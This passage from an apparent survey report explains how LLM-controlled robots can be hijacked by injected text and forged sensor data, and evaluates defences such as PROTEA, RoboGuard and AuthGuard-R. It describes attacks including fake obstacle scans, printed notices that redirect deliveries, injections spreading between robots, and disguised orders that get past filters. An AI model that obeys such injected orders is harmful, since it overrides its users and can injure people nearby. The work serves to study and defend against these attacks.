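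To test this, the researchers built a dataset called HarmPlan from 750 harmless household plans. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on, and inserted them into the plans. In easy cases, the harmful actions follow one another directly. In medium cases, two to four harmless actions separate them, and in hard cases, five or more.

The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the model judges the whole plan and the full description of the world in one call. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught.

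| Judge model | Precision: whole plan | Precision: PROTEA | Recall: whole plan | Recall: PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.807 | 0.940 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.754 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.689 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

For these models, PROTEA caught almost no additional harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. Judging from the figures, false alarms roughly doubled for GPT-4o-mini, rose almost sixfold for Grok-3-mini and rose more than eightfold for GPT-OSS-120B. When the models judged actions one at a time, they flagged harmless ones, such as approaching a bin or repeating a step.

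When three other models judged whole plans, recall was 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.53 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.51 for Phi-4. They missed the most when the harmful actions were far apart. Removing irrelevant objects improved their recall, and the full PROTEA method improved it further.

Altaweel and colleagues recommend either PROTEA or judging the whole plan for models that reason step by step, but judging the whole plan did better in their own results for those models. It also needs far fewer model calls, since PROTEA makes two per action, or about 40 for a plan with 20 actions.

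### When the checker receives the same false picture

All these systems depend on a correct description of the world. Suppose a checker with a rule against collisions gets its range readings from the same source as the planner, and an attacker sends both Dorzhiev's scan with false obstacles on every side. If the planner stops the robot, the checker approves, because stopping breaks no rule. If the planner orders the robot forward, perhaps because the camera shows an empty room, the checker blocks the movement. The robot stops either way, so the checker has made the attack more reliable. If the attacker hides a real obstacle instead, the checker may approve a movement that causes a collision.

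RoboGuard's rules also depend on the world model. In one run on the real robot, the user ordered it to find a person and collide with them. At first the world model contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about them and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software had added a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule against approaching them and blocked the next plan. If an attacker had kept the person out of the world model, RoboGuard would not have written that rule. An attacker could also close off corridors by adding people who weren't there.

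Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a severely compromised world model would lead to wrong rules, and they leave that problem to defences for perception. Injected instructions may also be able to reach the language model that writes the rules, because it receives the world model as text, including a name for each object. If the mapping software took a name from a printed label, the label's wording would enter that language model's prompt, even though RoboGuard keeps the user's request out of it.

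PROTEA starts with the robot's current description of the world. If that description lists a bottle of bleach as water, the judge is unlikely to flag a plan to serve it. A model then predicts the changes, so the description doesn't depend on new sensor readings during the check. A designer could compare these predictions with what the sensors later report. A mismatch could reveal a forged reading, though a failed grasp would also cause a mismatch.

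| System | What has to be correct | Source of the harm in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor by Yang and colleagues | Formulas; object states | The planner's own mistakes |
| RoboGuard | General rules; the rule-writing model; the world model | Jailbreaks in the user's request |
| RuleGraph | General rules; the models that write and judge plans; the world description | The user's instruction |
| PROTEA | The judging and predicting models; the starting description | Harmful actions inserted into finished plans |

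None of these tests included injected feedback. The results probably apply to injected instructions that leave the world description intact, because the checker receives the same harmful plan whatever caused it. They don't show how well the systems would handle context poisoning, which changes the description. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the checker a sensor that is separate from the planner's feedback, such as a bumper switch connected directly to the motor controller.

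### Safe actions that the user never ordered

Rules can cover harms such as a collision or entry into a forbidden area, but it is hard to write a rule against the wrong basket or the wrong delivery, which is wrong only because the user didn't order it. This may be partly why PROTEA's judge models had the most trouble with plans that threw away keys, wallets or phones, since putting something in a bin is an ordinary action.

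*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a second gate that checks whether the user authorised an action. The user confirms and cryptographically signs a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, limits and time. Software also labels each piece of information with its source. Before the robot acts, ordinary code compares the action with the mission.

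In one example, a hospital robot must take medicine to Station 101. A printed notice says that the station is closed and directs deliveries to Station 103. The planner may propose the new destination, but the gate rejects it because text read through the camera is not allowed to change the mission. If the notice is genuine, the operator can sign a new mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorised. A gate that checked only safety passed all 11, while the two gates together blocked all 11 and passed all seven legitimate actions. They then injected text into two planners' observations, labelled as camera text, speech transcripts or printed notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 of these actions.

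This perfect score mainly shows that the code worked, since each attack changed something the mission had fixed. The experiment involved no robot or simulator. The gate also depends on the mission being fully specified. An early version allowed a return to base when it shouldn't have, because the mission didn't state that the battery had to be low.

Adding that condition makes the gate depend on the battery reading, which an attacker could forge to meet the condition. If the robot's software reports that it is in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate may also approve a delivery to the wrong room. Nor can the gate settle choices the user has left open. In the earlier drone test, the planner had to decide which roof was safe, so a mission would probably have had to permit both. A false sign could still have directed the drone to the wrong one.

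*PlanGuard* (2026), a defence for software agents, works without a signed mission. A separate planner receives only the user's instruction and the available tools, and lists the actions needed. Software compares the agent's actions with this list, and a language model judges those that don't match exactly. A robot would often need that second check. If the planned action is to fetch an orange but there are only apples, the model has to decide whether an apple still fits the user's request.

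### Limits on speed and force

Some checks need no language model. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe simple rule-based filters that check actions just before the robot executes them. The motor controller can also cap speed and force, regardless of what the planner orders. A 40 kg robot moving at 1 metre a second has 20 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 40 × 1²). At half that speed, it has 5 joules, so a collision does less damage. Injected text can't raise the cap unless the planner has permission to change it.

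More flexible protection again depends on information about the surroundings. Taheri and colleagues describe VLSA, a system that corrects a robot arm's movement only when a collision is imminent. This interferes less with normal work than a low speed limit, but the system needs the obstacle's location, so false sensor data could cause errors.

A fixed cap on speed or force must be high enough for the most demanding legitimate task, so an attacker can order more than the current task needs and still stay below the cap. AuthGuard-R therefore includes narrower limits in each mission. Qwen2.5 7B followed injected orders to exceed these limits in all 20 trials, and the gate rejected every one. But limits on speed and force don't prevent harmful actions that need little of either, such as pouring bleach into a cup.

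### Human approval and the planner's explanations

A robot can ask a person to approve an action before carrying it out. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that can accept, reject or defer a task, using an analysis based on two international safety standards. The gate examines the user's command before planning begins, so it would miss an injection that arrives later. Only the system's second component, which monitors conditions during the task, could catch the injection's effects.

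For high-risk actions, AuthGuard-R can require signatures from several supervisors. Each approval applies to a particular action and state and expires after a set time, so an attacker can't reuse it for something else. Chepuri and Srivastava expect that waiting for people may take longer than the cryptography. A closed-loop robot would get little done if it needed approval at every step, so designers have to reserve it for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

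The operator also needs evidence unaltered by the attacker. If the robot asks whether it may use Station 103 and displays the forged notice as its reason, the operator may well agree. Calling Station 101 would be a better check. Frequent false alarms could also make people approve requests without looking closely. With Grok-3-mini as the judge, 31% of PROTEA's alarms in the HarmPlan tests were false. In ordinary use, where harmful plans should be much rarer, a larger share would be false.

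The planner's explanations can also help detect attacks. Zhang and colleagues instructed their planner to explain its commands and point out suspected attacks, and in the fruit-sorting tests almost every explanation after a successful attack mentioned the note. Software could therefore hold a plan for review whenever its explanation cites a sign, a voice or an operator's override. This would work less well against false facts, because the planner gives the same explanation for stopping whether an obstacle is real or invented.

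A planner's explanation can also make a dangerous plan look acceptable to a checker, so RuleGraph withholds explanations from its judge. A designer can still use explanations as warnings by letting them count only against a plan. For example, an explanation that mentions an operator's override would trigger a review, but no explanation could get a blocked action approved.

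## How far the published attack and defence figures can be trusted

A designer choosing a planner and a defence can usually compare published success rates within one study, but rarely between studies, because the researchers counted different things.

### One run, five scores

Suppose a robot is putting food away when it reads an injected order to break a mug and then an egg. The planner adds both steps to its plan. The robot drives to the mug and breaks it, fails to find the egg, and then finishes the user's task. The table shows roughly how this run would score under five methods.

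| Study | What the researchers count | One of their results | Score for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | The attacker's choice appears in the written plan | 27.0% for GPT-4o | Attack succeeded |
| Dorzhiev | The robot receives a command to move the attacker's way | 83.5%, average of five models | Attack succeeded |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Share of the attacker's steps completed | 0.70 for one wording | 0.50 |
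| Burbano and colleagues, flight simulator | Where the drone finally lands | 92% | Attack failed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attacks detected, and whether the robot reaches its own target | 30.8% average improvement | Full marks for reaching the target |

The figures of 92% for drones and 27% for sorting robots therefore don't show that drones are three times as vulnerable.

Some definitions of success are also narrower than they sound. Dorzhiev's speech test measured the outcome by the forward speed in the robot's command, so the robot didn't have to arrive anywhere. In their driving test, Burbano and colleagues defined the correct action as the model's most frequent answer over eleven runs without a sign. A success there shows that the sign changed the model's decision, but a person might have disagreed with the original decision.

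### Photographs, simulators and robots

Most of the sign tests used still images. These are good for testing the planner alone, since every model receives the same scene, but the robot can't move closer, look again or drop what it is holding.

The success rate also depends on whether the attacker had that photograph in advance. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing picture, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof in 84% of trials. On new pictures, the same signs worked in only 48%. Signs designed for many pictures at once had a lower success rate on those pictures but worked almost as well on new ones. A rate measured on the images used to tune an attack can therefore considerably overstate the danger to a moving robot.

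The researchers also added artificial rain to the images and took the results as evidence that the attack still works in bad weather. InternVL's attack success rates rose by about ten percentage points in the rain. Rain seems unlikely to make a sign more effective, and the paper doesn't report how often the model made the same mistakes on rainy images without a sign, so the rain itself may have caused the extra mistakes.

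A simulator adds movement and consequences, but only the consequences its programmers included. Nagaraja and colleagues had a robot slice bread, lettuce, a tomato and an egg. Without an attack, it sliced 63% of the items. When a notice in the observation field told it to break the egg and a mug, it sliced 90%. The attack appeared to help because the simulator lets a robot slice an egg that it has already broken. A robot that had broken a real egg could have sliced at most three of the four items.

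Simulated robots also carry out physical actions more reliably than real ones. In the same study, they completed almost all of the attacker's actions that the planner ordered, with an average gap of two percentage points between attempted and completed steps. With Robocurve's real arms, the models often failed to finish the dangerous tasks they attempted. Clumsiness therefore prevents some harm at present, though it could also cause some, and it will presumably decrease as robots improve.

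Of the four sign studies, only the one by Ling, Hu and colleagues had a real vehicle send images to a model and receive navigation commands. Dorzhiev worked in a simulator, and limited USB bandwidth restricted his attempt to add a real camera. The multi-robot study also used a simulator, with the injected text written directly into the prompt.

### Five runs and a hundred runs

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the exact interval is the rate *p* at which so many failures in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

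(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

For five runs, *p* is 52%. An attack that never worked in five attempts could therefore work about half the time.

| Result | What it measured | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | Runs in which an injection spread to the second robot, with separate model calls | 0–52% |
| 3 of 5 | The same, with one shared call | 15–95% |
| 5 of 5 | An earlier test of the same shared call | 48–100% |
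| 0 of 20 | Harmless commands that Dorzhiev's filter blocked | 0–17% |
| 61 of 100 | Runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed an order with role markers | 51–71% |

The first two rows are the evidence that separate calls protect a robot's teammates. If the calls made no difference and the injection was going to spread in three of the ten runs anyway, all three would fall in the shared-call group by chance one time in twelve, so the result is suggestive at best. But Nagaraja and colleagues had tested the shared call before. If both tests count, the injection spread in eight of ten runs with a shared call and none of five with separate calls, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The defence also has a plausible mechanism, so its effect is probably real, though its size is unknown.

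The last row comes from the clearest example of a misleading small sample. The order with role markers succeeded in five out of five runs, but in a hundred runs it succeeded 61 times. The two results are consistent, since 61% lies inside the interval for five out of five. An attack with a 61% success rate would succeed in all five runs about 8% of the time (0.61⁵).

Part of the apparent drop arose because Dorzhiev counted late answers as failed attacks. In 15 of the 100 runs, the planner's answer didn't arrive within eight seconds. The attack succeeded in 72% of the other 85 runs. On a faster connection, the same model would presumably have looked more vulnerable.

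Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs per attack. This reduces the uncertainty about that attack, but repeating one wording can't show how other wordings would do. Disguised orders got past his filter and moved the robot in 10.2% of trials. If all 570 trials were independent, the interval would be about 8% to 13%. But only two of the 19 wordings ever succeeded. Counting wordings instead of trials gives an interval of 1% to 33%, which is the relevant one for judging whether a new wording would succeed.

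Neither interval accounts for mistakes in the experiment. Dorzhiev reports that he first measured a bypass rate of 52.6%, then found that he had tested a simplified version of the filter and corrected the figure to 10.2%. A programming error like this can matter far more than sample size, and few of these results have been independently replicated, which might reveal such errors.

### Defences that have only met familiar attacks

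An attacker can choose an attack after learning about the defence, but most of these tests used attacks that the researchers had fixed beforehand. The resulting rates therefore overstate how well the defences work. Dorzhiev's filter, for example, stopped all the familiar orders but not all the disguised ones.

Text masking has the most impressive figure, with no successful attacks in 5,400 trials. However, Samarakoon and colleagues had only 60 attack photographs, showing each of 20 notes on three table layouts. The other trials repeated those photographs with different commands and models, which did not test the masking again because the software processes the photograph before any model receives it. No failures in 60 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, even for notes of the same kind.

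Nagaraja and colleagues tested their own defence by writing twelve new versions of the injection after separate calls had kept the second robot from following the original. Seven targeted the shared list of subtasks and four the shared memory. Each of these eleven was run once, and none made the second robot carry out the attacker's action. The twelfth, which presented that action as a way to protect the food the robot was handling, succeeded through the shared memory in one of five runs. In four of the five, the second robot's explanations repeated the false story.

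The eleven failures are weak evidence that those versions don't work. A version that succeeds in a fifth of runs would still fail a single trial 80% of the time, and a persistent attacker would try each version more than once.

### Older planners and current models

Most of the robot results are for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small open models, with exceptions such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Developers have since trained their leading models much more heavily against injection. The best figures come from software agents, which read web pages and documents instead of signs.

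According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a strong attack that succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be 99%. So the attack apparently succeeds within a few attempts in some situations but keeps failing in others, however often the attacker tries.

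Attack success rates for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports, from the developer's documentation, that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, which covers a separate benchmark, lists the same model at 10.7%, GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6%.

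VentureBeat gives an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 of 7.03% per attempt in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards, and about 31% in a browser before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but even if the scenarios were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.8%. In a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

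According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed in OpenAI's tests on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which were typed into the chat, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which were hidden in content that an agent processed. Attacks through a robot's environmental feedback resemble the indirect kind.

These are mostly the developers' own tests, and the problem of familiar attacks applies to them too. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser from 8.0% to 1.4%, but the attacker was an in-house program that combined techniques already known to work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to a 0% success rate for injection attacks.

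The trend suggests that a current model in a robot will probably follow a plain injected order less often than GPT-4o did, if the software marks text from signs and microphones as outside data. The size of the improvement is unknown, because the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in one kind of software and 17.8% in another, and a camera image of a warehouse differs more from both settings than they differ from each other. A robot that pastes overheard speech into the user's message would lose much of the benefit, because the model would receive the attacker's words as the user's. Robot builders also may not get the safeguards that a model developer puts around its own browser product.

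The software tests also measure whether an agent obeys injected instructions. They don't cover false reports that an obstacle exists or a task is done, so Opus 5's result gives no reason to think it would doubt such reports. The older robot results may still be a fair guide to these attacks.

A good score also expires when the model changes. An operator whose provider replaces a cloud model would need to repeat the tests.

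### From a test rate to a real risk

Researchers staged all the robot attacks behind these figures, so a success rate of 27% means that 27% of the staged attacks worked. Estimating how often a robot in a warehouse or a hospital will be hijacked also requires knowing how often people try, which these experiments don't measure.

The harm from each successful attack also differs between systems. Huang and colleagues point out that injection against an ordinary chatbot affects only its digital output. A 2% success rate might be tolerable for an assistant that drafts emails for review but intolerable for a robot that handles medicine.

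Incident reports could fill part of this gap, but only if operators recognise the attacks. An operator who recorded only the robot's movements would probably mistake the effect of a sign or a forged report for a malfunction. To tell the difference, they would need the camera images, the transcripts and the full prompt from each step.
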